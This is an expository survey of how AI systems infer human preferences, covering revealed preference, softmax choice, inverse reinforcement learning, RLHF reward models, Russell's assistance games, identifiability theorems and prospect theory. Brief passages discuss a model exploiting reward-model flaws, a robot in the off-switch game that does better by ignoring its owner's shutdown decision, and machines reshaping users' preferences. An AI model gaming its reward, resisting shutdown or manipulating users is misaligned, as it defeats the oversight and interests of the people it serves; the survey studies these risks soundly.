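# Inferring human preferences for AI design: what psychology, economics, political theory and moral philosophy contribute

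## How preferences are inferred from choices

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists have done it with shopping records since the mid-twentieth century, and with commuters' choices of transport since the 1970s. AI developers now do it on a far larger scale. Route planners learn from the roads drivers take, video sites from clicks, and chatbots from which of two answers a paid rater picks.

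A choice on its own is weak evidence of what a person wants. Inferring a preference from it requires an assumption about how people choose. Most systems make roughly the same assumption, that people have a stable ranking of the options and usually, but not always, pick the option they rank higher. Psychologists, economists, political theorists and moral philosophers have all found problems with this assumption. How much those problems matter for AI design depends on how the inference works.

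### Preference, utility and the rational agent

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. A dieter who would enjoy cake more but on balance ranks fruit higher prefers the fruit. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the two conditions that theorists usually put on such rankings. The ranking must be complete, meaning that the person can rank any two options, and transitive, meaning that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. If both conditions hold, an observer can assign every option a number, its utility, with higher numbers for preferred options. At this stage the numbers represent only the order of the options, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preferences as utilities of 1, 10 and 1,000.

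The rational-agent model adds behaviour to the ranking by assuming that a person has consistent preferences and accurate beliefs, and chooses the best available option. The assumption about beliefs matters because a man who leaves his umbrella at home may not mind getting wet, or he may think it won't rain. An observer can infer his preference from his behaviour only by assuming that he knows the forecast. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the engineering version of this idea the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine picks the actions that best achieve it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he traces the idea from Aristotle through Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 replaced money with utility as the thing to maximise, to the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

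Utility can't be observed directly, so in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she has revealed a preference for A over B. The idea can be tested, because if she buys B the following week when she could still afford A, no single strict ranking can explain both purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function if and only if it contains no contradictory cycles, including those that run through many baskets.

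Revealed preference, though, assumes that the observer knows what the shopper turned down, which is easy with two baskets on a table and hard in a city full of shops. It also assumes that her ranking stays the same from week to week, because a shopper who has changed her mind fails the test just as an inconsistent one does.

### The softmax choice rule

Real people fail it all the time. Faced with the same two options on different days, they will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other, and a theory that allows no slips has nothing to offer once a slip occurs. The standard repair is to predict probabilities. Under the softmax choice rule, the chance of choosing an option rises exponentially with its utility. For two options A and B, with utilities u(A) and u(B), it comes to

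P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [u(A) − u(B)])).

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Economists call the rule the logit model, and some AI researchers call it Boltzmann rationality.

The formula can be derived by assuming that a person adds a random disturbance to each option's utility at the moment of choice and picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail, the result is exactly the softmax rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that Gaussian noise leads instead to an older rule from psychology, the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Researchers mostly prefer Gumbel noise because it simplifies the algebra, which is no evidence that human error has this shape.

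If a user's utility is 1 higher for one chatbot answer than for another, the user picks the better answer 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

An AI developer has to run this calculation backwards. The developer sees that users picked one answer 73% of the time and wants to know how much better it is. The formula gives only the product of β and the utility gap, which here is 1. A gap of 0.2 with a reliable chooser (β = 5) fits the data as well as a gap of 5 with an unreliable one (β = 0.2). The developer can still rank the two answers, because the one that wins more often has the higher utility for any positive β. But the size of the gap matters when the system has to trade it against something else. If the better answer takes longer to produce, and the wait lowers the user's utility by 0.5, the wait is worth it when the gap is 5 but not when it is 0.2.

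The common practice is to set β to 1 and measure utility in units of noise. This is harmless for one person, but across many people it amounts to assuming that they are all equally reliable, so a careful person's mild preference looks the same as a careless person's strong one. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also uses the time each rater takes to answer, to account for raters who want different things, but its method still relies on an assumption equivalent to giving every rater the same β.

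The softmax rule allows only for random errors, which become rarer as the stakes rise and average out over enough choices. A person who always gives too much weight to a possible loss is making a systematic error. More data won't remove that error, and a machine using the softmax rule will interpret it as a preference.

Researchers disagree about what the noise represents. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares two fields that arrived at the same formula separately. In econometrics, following Daniel McFadden's 1973 work, the noise represents things the chooser knows and the observer doesn't. A commuter who takes the slow bus has a reason, perhaps a friend on board. In one branch of machine learning, the noise represents mistakes. So when 27% of users pick the "worse" answer, an economist would say it was the better answer for them, while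 the other reading is that they made a mistake. The data are identical either way, but a machine designed to help those users would have to give them what they picked in the first case and perhaps something else in the second.

### Learning a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, applies this reasoning to whole sequences of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, the machine-learning counterpart of utility, and finds behaviour that scores well on it. That works for chess, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, but it is much less clear what reward function would teach a robot to scramble an egg. IRL instead starts from people's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

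In a sequence of choices, each action affects what is possible later as well as the immediate payoff. The softmax rule therefore applies to the immediate reward plus the discounted future reward. A widely used version of the method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed between 2008 and 2010, works roughly as follows for drivers. The analyst picks features of a route, such as distance and hills, and guesses a weight for each. The algorithm works out how a softmax chooser with those weights would drive, then compares the result with the real trips. If the simulated driver climbs more hills than the real drivers do, the algorithm lowers the weight on hills and tries again. It stops when the feature totals for the simulated and real trips match. Rawat and Rust show that this is very nearly the procedure econometricians had been using since the 1980s to estimate preferences from sequences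 of decisions.

Ziebart's group tried the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in trips they had held back. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. These results are good for prediction but are weaker evidence of what drivers want, because mathematicians have proved that quite different reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

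Inferring people's preferences can help a machine predict their behaviour in new situations, where simply copying what they have done before gives little guidance. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom changed the rate, so past behaviour gives little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would respond to tax rates the country had never tried. Researchers apply IRL to self-driving cars in the hope that inferred preferences will likewise extend to new situations. Such predictions are only as good as the inferred preferences, which rest on the assumption that the people in the data were choosing well. Rawat and Rust observe that people evidently aren't perfect optimisers, since the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess, and that relatively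 few researchers have worked on inferring the rewards of people who choose imperfectly.

### How chatbots learn from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the softmax rule to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. First, developers train a model to imitate good human-written answers. These are expensive, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is often no single correct answer. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, so in the second stage annotators, whom the developer pays to judge outputs, see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. In an example the paper takes from a public dataset, an annotator compared two models' answers to a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa,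 as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

The developer then fits a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer now produces a single score. This is done with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax rule for two options, with β set to 1. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 50% and incurs a penalty of 0.69, the negative logarithm of one half. The penalty falls to 0.05 if the preferred answer scores 3 points higher than the other, and rises to 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over many thousands of comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that this is logistic regression, a standard statistical tool, and that only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score has no effect.

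In the third stage the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its first-stage version. Without it, the model may learn to produce answers that exploit flaws in the reward model and that no annotator would like. Some newer methods merge the last two stages but still use the Bradley–Terry model.

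The second stage would be familiar to an economist. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, identifies the reward model as a binary logit and adds that fitting one score to many annotators commits the developer to a way of combining their preferences. Rawat also distinguishes RLHF from IRL. IRL uses data from people pursuing their own ends, such as getting to work. In RLHF, annotators judge text, often in answer to someone else's question, and their choices may be a poor guide to what the person who asked would have wanted.

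A single comparison records which response the annotator preferred, but not why. The annotator in the South African example may have cared about the correct name, the caution, the courtesy or just the length. *Lecture 8*, from the slides that go with Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, lists further difficulties: preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular when the material is complex. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that the Bradley–Terry model requires preferences to be transitive and to depend only on score differences, and that people violate both conditions in practice.

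### Russell's three principles

Both methods treat human behaviour as evidence about what a machine should do. Russell has turned that idea into a general proposal for AI. He worries about the standard model because he thinks people can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine pursuing a wrong objective will resist correction. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposed three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is "the ultimate source of information" about them.

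In a passage reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says he wants machines to get him the right pizza and not accidentally destroy the human race. By "preferences" he means wants like these, not moral principles. He suggests that machines could learn a separate predictive model for each person on Earth.

The assistance game formalises the proposal. It has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's job is to maximise the human's payoff, but only the human knows the payoffs. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the human might want, and updates these probabilities as it observes the human. The human knows the robot is there and may act so as to teach it, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) the human behaves as if unobserved.

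The best-known result concerns the off switch. Suppose a robot is about to rearrange a kitchen, and estimates an 80% chance that the owner would value the result at 10 and a 20% chance that the owner would value it at −10. Going ahead is worth 6 on average. If the robot first lets the owner decide whether to switch it off, and the owner always decides correctly, the average rises to 8, because the owner prevents every bad result. So the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. Now suppose the owner decides correctly only 73% of the time. Letting the owner decide is then worth 5.3 on average, and the robot does better by ignoring the owner. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on the robot's estimate of how rational people are. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* mentions later versions of the game with imperfectly rational humans, and with humans who don't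 know their own preferences.

Russell acknowledges that his proposal leaves questions to other fields. The one he considers most relevant to moral philosophy and the social sciences is how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. This includes how to treat the preferences of evil people and wants that people can satisfy only by being better off than their neighbours, and how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. He also asks how a machine should decide for someone whose preferences change over time, and how to keep it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He thinks social media algorithms already do something close to this, since a system rewarded for clicks gains by making its users more predictable. Some critics doubt that preferences are the right target at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces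 their objections to older disputes in economics, decision theory and philosophy, and finds that mainstream alignment practice has not yet taken them into account.

Each of the four disciplines addresses a different part of the problem. Economics supplies models of choice and experiments that measure how people treat risk, delay and other people's welfare. Psychology studies how people arrive at an answer and why the same person may give a different one a month later. Political theory deals with disagreement between people and with preferences shaped by hardship or discussion, while moral philosophy asks which preferences deserve weight. The disciplines also draw on different kinds of evidence. A proof can establish what would remain unknown even with unlimited data, but not how often that matters in practice. Experiments and repeated surveys measure departures from the rational-agent model,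 usually in one narrow setting. Tests of algorithms show whether accounting for a departure improves the inference, and they are clearest in simulations, where the researcher knows the true preferences. Deployed systems provide a great deal of data on real behaviour but almost no independent record of what users wanted. Votes and deliberations show what groups will choose, but judging whether they should have chosen it requires argument.

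## What can be proved about inferring preferences from behaviour

Proofs about preference inference assume unlimited data, so that the observer knows exactly how often a person takes each action in each situation. Theorists then work out what the observer still cannot know. They call a quantity identifiable if such data would determine it.

### A perfectly rational person

Start with someone who plans ahead perfectly and knows where each action leads. If she obeys the softmax rule with β = 1, then, as Rawat and Rust show, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their long-run values:

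log[P(A) / P(B)] = Q(A) − Q(B),

where Q(A) is the long-run value of action A, its immediate reward plus the discounted future reward. The frequencies fix these differences and nothing more. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The frequencies supply only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. One number per situation is missing, even if the observer already knows the person's beliefs and how heavily she discounts the future.

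Suppose a student revises on 73% of the evenings before a weekly test. She may dislike revising (a utility of −1) but value being ready for the test (a utility of 2), or she may enjoy revising (a utility of 1) and not care about the test. Either way, revising is better for her than not revising by 1, and the softmax rule gives 73%. If the school drops the test, she will revise on only 27% of evenings under the first explanation, but still on 73% under the second. An observer with a complete record of the earlier evenings can't tell which to expect.

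Computer scientists call the step from one explanation to the other reward shaping. Take any reward function and give every situation an arbitrary number h. Then change the reward for each action as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × h(next situation) − h(current situation),

where γ is the discount factor and h(next situation) is an average if the outcome is uncertain. Over a whole sequence of actions the additions and subtractions cancel, leaving only the h of the starting point, which she can't affect. Every plan keeps its rank, so her behaviour stays the same. In the student's case (with γ = 1), setting h to 2 for being ready for the test and 0 for everything else moves the value of 2 from the test to the revising. The cancelling works only as long as each action leads where it used to lead, which is why the two explanations part company when the test goes.

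An observer can construct one reward function in this family without any insight, by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. This gives −0.31 for revising and −1.31 for not revising. It fits the data perfectly, and the same method works for anyone, but it assumes in effect that people like doing whatever they tend to do. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the observer has found the right rewards. It is no evidence of rationality either, because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, the softmax model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being taken.

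The same paper proves that any of the equivalent reward functions can be used to compare two plans in the environment where the observer watched the person, as long as the discounting is the same. For example, always revising scores 1 more than never revising under all three of the student's reward functions. The ambiguity becomes a problem when circumstances change, and coping with such changes was a main reason for inferring preferences instead of copying behaviour.

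There are two standard ways to remove the ambiguity. One is to find, in every situation, an action whose reward the observer already knows. The other rewards can then be calculated. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction by Lee and colleagues, who set the reward for abandoning the story at zero to work out what readers get from each chapter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that knowing an average reward across the actions is enough. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are far from harmless. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits perfectly, but the other rewards and predictions for new circumstances may be wrong too.

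The other way is to watch the person in different environments. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. For the student, evenings with and without a test would be enough.

In 2018 Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. When they used a common method, the learned reward depended partly on how the intact body moved, and the ant failed completely. When they used a method designed to separate the reward from the body's movement, the ant developed a new crawling gait. The second method's guarantee holds only if rewards depend solely on the situation and the outcome of each action is certain. Rawat and Rust point out that economic choices rarely satisfy either condition.

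So far the observer has known the person's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that beliefs can stay hidden even when the agent is optimal and the observer can see its reward. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each affects its present patients. Suppose new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models of the disease can make the same predictions for every present patient but imply that different treatments are better for the new ones. From the system's behaviour, the observer can infer only that the advantage it sees in the second treatment lies between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. That range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

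### Dropping the assumption of rationality

Theorists know what extra information would remove these ambiguities. It is harder to infer the preferences of a man who eats dessert every night and regrets it every morning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models such a person as a reward function and a planner, which is the process, biases included, that turns the reward function into behaviour. The observer knows what he does in every possible situation and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce that behaviour.

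In a sensible pair, dessert might give him pleasure worth 6 tonight and do harm worth 10 later, with his planner counting anything later at half its value. At night he weighs a pleasure of 6 against a harm of 5, so he eats. In the morning the pleasure is over and the harm is still to come.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. They prove it in one line, by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. No observation can rule out this planner, though nobody would seriously propose it for a real person. They then construct three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function that fit anyone's behaviour, and a fourth that reverses the signs of both parts of any starting pair. For the man with the dessert, these pairs are as follows.

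| Pair | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Pleasure worth 6 tonight, less harm worth 10 later | Halves the weight of anything later |
| Indifferent | Nothing: every action scores 0 | Follows a fixed script |
| Greedy | Eating dessert and complaining about it score 1, all else 0 | Takes the highest-scoring action each time |
| Anti-greedy | Eating dessert and complaining about it score −1, all else 0 | Takes the lowest-scoring action each time |
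| Sensible, both signs reversed | To avoid the taste (worth 6) and to suffer the harm (worth 10) | Reverses every sign, then halves the weight of anything later |

His regret doesn't show which pair is right, because expressing regret is also behaviour, and every pair in the table accounts for it. Changing his environment, which would have settled the student's case, doesn't help either, because the script already includes what he does there. Yet the pairs call for opposite kinds of help. A household robot that accepted the sensible pair would keep dessert out of the house, while one that accepted the greedy pair would serve it.

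Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever such a robot does, it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall under some reward function compatible with everything it has seen. Two opposite reward functions show why. Suppose plans score between −50 and 50 on the first, and the second reverses every score. The worst possible shortfall is 100. A plan that scores 10 on the first falls short by 40, but it scores −10 on the second and falls short by 60. The safest plan scores 0 and falls short by 50 on both. The result concerns the worst case and gives no probability for the unfavourable reward functions. To call them unlikely, the observer needs some reason to prefer one pair to another.

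### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this impossibility result holds even if simpler explanations count as more probable. That assumption generally removes similar impossibility results elsewhere in machine learning. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

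In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function yields the person's behaviour. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to this minimum. The sensible pair and its reversal differ by two minus signs.

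Theorem 1 and the bound on shortfall hold without any appeal to simplicity, but the claims about complexity depend on the programming language. The argument would fail in a language that used the single symbol "0" for the sensible pair and very long strings for all the others. Changing languages alters complexities only by a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann define a language as reasonable if the wrapping operations are short in it, and the proofs then follow quickly. They depend heavily on this condition, which is easy to accept because picking the highest-scoring action takes a single loop in most languages.

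Their last step, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, is only a conjecture. The planner in a sensible pair has to include details such as the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple recipe without finding one.

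I don't think — 

so the man with the dessert might say — I just eat. If that were literally true, the fixed script would be the right account of him. But if his behaviour really does come from something like a planner working on a reward function, the sensible pair could be the shortest program for it, however complicated it is. Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments show that the sensible pair contains a great deal of information. They don't show that a much shorter program would produce the same behaviour. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its reversal would be only a few symbols longer, and a difference of a few symbols can depend on the choice of language.

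Other measures of simplicity are little better. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the fixed script, which takes about as long to run as the behaviour it reproduces. It also does not rule out the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if the planner may read the reward function's source code, though Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch that proof. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three, but there is no reason to expect the remaining pairs to be sensible.

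### Mistakes and revealed preference in economics

The economists Kőszegi and Rabin had reached a similar result ten years earlier. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) shows that any behaviour, combined with any claim about what is good for the person, is consistent with perfect rationality. Their extreme example is someone who picks cake over a painful death whenever she has the choice, but who would be happiest if death were forced on her. Letting her decide whether to have the choice doesn't help, because that is also a choice. A more ordinary case is a man who always shares when he can. He may enjoy giving, or he may give out of guilt and wish that nobody had asked. Economists rule out such cases by assuming that well-being doesn't depend on which options were available, but no record of choices can confirm that assumption.

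Kőszegi and Rabin conclude from this that economists may make other assumptions where those are more plausible. Their *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) sets out a three-step method. The economist first assumes just enough about preferences for a person's bets to reveal her beliefs, then compares those beliefs with the facts. If they differ, the economist looks for a general theory of the mistake that also explains the person's behaviour elsewhere.

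A woman is betting on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet paying $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one paying $85 on heads and $120 on tails. The bet she takes is worth $2.50 less on average. When she has seen no flips, she takes whichever bet is worth more on average. Assuming that she cares about the money and not about which side the coin lands on, she must believe that tails is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy. If she maximises her expected winnings, she must put the chance of tails above about 54%.

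Once the economist knows about the mistake, it is possible to infer her tastes from her other choices. After three heads, she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She is giving up a piece of fruit to have oranges on tails, the side she expects, so she likes oranges better than apples. An observer who assumed she was rational about coins would have had to conclude that she likes betting on tails after heads, and could have learned nothing about which fruit she prefers.

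Rawat and Rust mention a real example of the same logic. Tennis players serve to win, so economists can treat winning as the known reward and infer what professional players believe about where to aim.

The method works well when a belief can be checked against a fact, such as whether a coin is fair. It can also test people's beliefs about their own behaviour. The man with the dessert could bet each morning on whether he will eat it that night. If he keeps betting that he won't and then eats it, he is mistaken about himself. If he bets that he will, and does, he has no false belief for the method to detect. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge a related difficulty with people who never restrict their own options. Such a person may wrongly expect to resist temptation, or may rationally dislike restricting herself, and in simple settings her behaviour looks the same either way.

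### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

Working systems assume a single planner, usually perfect optimisation, the softmax rule or a close relative of it, so it matters how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred preferences are wrong too. Theorists call a mismatch between the assumed planner and the real one misspecification. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for each standard model to tolerate a given mismatch. Some mismatches do little harm. For example, a wrong guess at β doesn't change the ranking of the options.

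Some mismatches between the assumed model of behaviour and how people actually behave can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function, even when the mismatch is very mild. Skalse and Abate reach this conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which characterises exactly which departures from the assumed model keep the error within a chosen tolerance.

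A calculation with the softmax rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a person's utility is 20 higher for a safe option than for a disastrous one, but she presses the wrong button one time in a thousand. A softmax chooser with β = 1 would pick the disaster only about twice in a billion choices. A machine that assumes she follows this rule, and sees her pick the disaster once in a thousand choices, infers a utility gap of 6.9. It predicts her choices almost perfectly but understates her aversion to disaster by nearly two thirds.

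The error can also reverse the ranking. A machine that assumes the man with the dessert weighs the future properly will infer that the pleasure outweighs the harm, though on the sensible account the dessert leaves him worse off by 4 each night.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies how a machine should act when several reward functions fit the evidence. It proposes choosing the action whose worst-case loss over all those functions is smallest, whereas most existing methods pick one function arbitrarily and treat it as the truth. Suppose the evidence shows that an hour of quiet is worth either 2 or 8 to a user, and the machine has to estimate its value. By this rule the best estimate is 5, which is off by 3 in either case, even though the evidence rules out 5 as the true value. The worst-case loss, here 3, measures how uninformative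 the evidence is for the task. If the task allows an error of at most 1, the machine needs more evidence or a weaker guarantee.

This is a clear improvement on picking arbitrarily, but the guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among the candidates, and a wrong model of how people choose can exclude it. Allowing every possible planner would include the true function, but then every reward function would fit the behaviour, and the worst-case loss would again be at least half the maximum.

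### Can shared assumptions close the gap?

The main reply to these results is that people do judge what others want and when others are acting foolishly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Since their theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that with a small set of them, the rest could be inferred from data.

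Weak assumptions are enough to make the absurd cases implausible. If we assume that people usually get what they want when the choice is easy and they understand it, the fixed script, the anti-greedy pair and the reversed pair all become implausible. Adding the assumption that people generally mean it when they express regret makes the greedy pair implausible too. In the coin example, one assumption that hardly anyone would dispute was enough to reveal both a mistake and a preference. The theorems don't rule out inferring preferences, but they show that a machine can't do it without assumptions that someone has to supply, either as criteria for what counts as a mistake or through tasks whose rewards the researcher already knows.

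Cases are harder when two sensible accounts remain. Perhaps at night the man with the dessert gives too little weight to his health. Or perhaps the harm is really worth only 5, he is right to eat, and in the morning he exaggerates the harm because the pleasure is over. On both accounts he is fairly competent and means what he says, but only on the second should the robot serve dessert.

People may not share assumptions on this point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite 1974 work in which Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles on which many people violate the standard axioms of rational choice. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong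 and Mindermann use these findings to argue that human judgements of rationality are complex. The findings also suggest that people's assumptions differ.

Examining how a person reaches a decision might help identify preferences that behaviour alone can't reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker against a very confident Bob, and calls. She may want to win his money and judge her chances by the cards, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge her chances by his confidence, which suggests he will win. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, a reader could check whether the code estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the names in the code meant what they seemed to mean. A human brain has no such labels, so interpreting it would also require assumptions.

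Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise a more basic objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and then try to reconstruct the underlying preferences, because this assumes that inside each person is a rational agent with consistent preferences. The assumption is fairly safe for the woman betting on coins, who would probably change her bets if she understood that past tosses don't affect the next one. It is much less safe for the man with the dessert. If he has no settled ranking beneath his evening and morning selves, neither account of him is the true one, and the robot's designers have to decide which self it should serve.

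## Choice experiments on risk, delay and other people's welfare

Someone observing a person's everyday choices rarely knows which options she turned down or what odds she thought she faced. In a choice experiment, the researcher sets both. Psychologists and economists have used this control to measure how people depart from the rational-agent model when outcomes are risky, delayed, or affect someone else. A machine that ignores these departures can make very large errors. Researchers have also found formulas that describe the departures with only a few unknown parameters, and a machine could use such a formula as its model of the planner.

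### Risk and prospect theory

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people an imaginary choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the certain money. When the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000. Someone who makes both of these choices cannot be maximising expected utility, because the second pair is the first with every probability divided by four.

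Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to account for such answers. It changes the standard formula in two places. First, people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and not their total wealth. In the version of 1992 the value function is

v(gain of x) = x^0.88 and v(loss of x) = −λ × x^0.88.

The exponent makes each extra dollar count slightly less than the one before. Loss aversion, λ, is the extra weight on losses, which Tversky and Kahneman put at 2.25. Second, people replace each probability p with a decision weight:

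w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c),

where c is about 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. To value a bet that may bring either a gain or a loss, a person multiplies the value of each by its decision weight and adds the two.

For gains, the formula gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.055 and a 99% chance a weight of 0.91, so it overweights small chances and underweights near-certainties. This explains the puzzle of the 3,000 pounds. An 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.61, which makes the certain option attractive. Chances of 20% and 25% get weights of 0.26 and 0.29, which are so close that people choose the larger prize.

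Someone who follows these formulas exactly would value a 1% chance of $1,000 at about $37, though its average payoff is $10, and a 99% chance at about $900, though its average payoff is $990. A machine that assumes expected utility will infer from the first choice that she likes risk and from the second that she dislikes it. It could also infer that she has the odds wrong. That explanation is less likely in the laboratory, where the odds are printed on the page, but with a real lottery ticket or insurance policy the machine can't easily distinguish a distorted weight from a mistaken belief.

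The 1979 results came from small samples but have mostly replicated. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and the amounts. With all countries pooled, 94% of the questions gave the original result, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions. The effects were usually smaller than in 1979. In the second choice above, for example, people were split almost evenly, though they still shifted towards the 4,000 when the certain option was removed. The weakest finding was that people who avoid risk when they stand to gain will seek it when they stand to lose, which appeared in 73% of the tests across countries.

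Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory could account for 91% of individual choices. That figure overstates the support for prospect theory, because some version of the theory fits any choice that expected utility fits. The share of choices that fit prospect theory alone, 47%, is more informative. About one choice in eleven fit neither theory, so a machine that applied prospect theory to everyone would still be wrong about some people.

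### What expected utility infers from a refused bet

Suppose a woman can take an even bet to win $150 or lose $100. On average the bet is worth $25 to her, yet many people would refuse it. Prospect theory explains why. With λ = 2, and ignoring the exponent and the decision weights to keep the sum simple, the bet is worth

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25.

Expected utility theory has no loss-aversion parameter λ. In the theory, people turn down a favourable bet with known odds only because money is worth less to them the more they have. That can explain caution about large sums, but *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows that it can't explain caution about small ones.

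His argument can be worked through for the $150 bet. Take the average value of the last $100 the woman owns as 1 per dollar. If she refuses the bet, the next $150 must be worth no more to her than the $100 she might lose, which is at most 2/3 per dollar. If she would also refuse the bet when she was $150 richer, the following $150 are worth at most 2/3 of that, or 4/9 per dollar, and so on. The value of all the money she could ever win is therefore at most

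150 × (2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + …) = 300.

Losing $300 would reduce her utility by at least 300 units, since each of those dollars is worth at least 1 unit to her. A machine that uses expected utility to model her refusal must therefore predict that she would turn down an even chance of losing $300 or winning any sum, however large.

Rabin shows that the problem largely remains even though she might accept the $150 bet if she were rich. Anyone who refuses to risk $100 for $150 will also refuse to risk it for $125. Suppose all we know about someone is that she refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $125 whenever she has less than $100,000, and that extra money never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer. Starting from $90,000, she would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $600 or gaining $36 billion.

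Some economists reply that expected utility can be applied to the income from each bet rather than to total wealth. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but it does so by measuring outcomes from the person's current position, which is the reference point in prospect theory.
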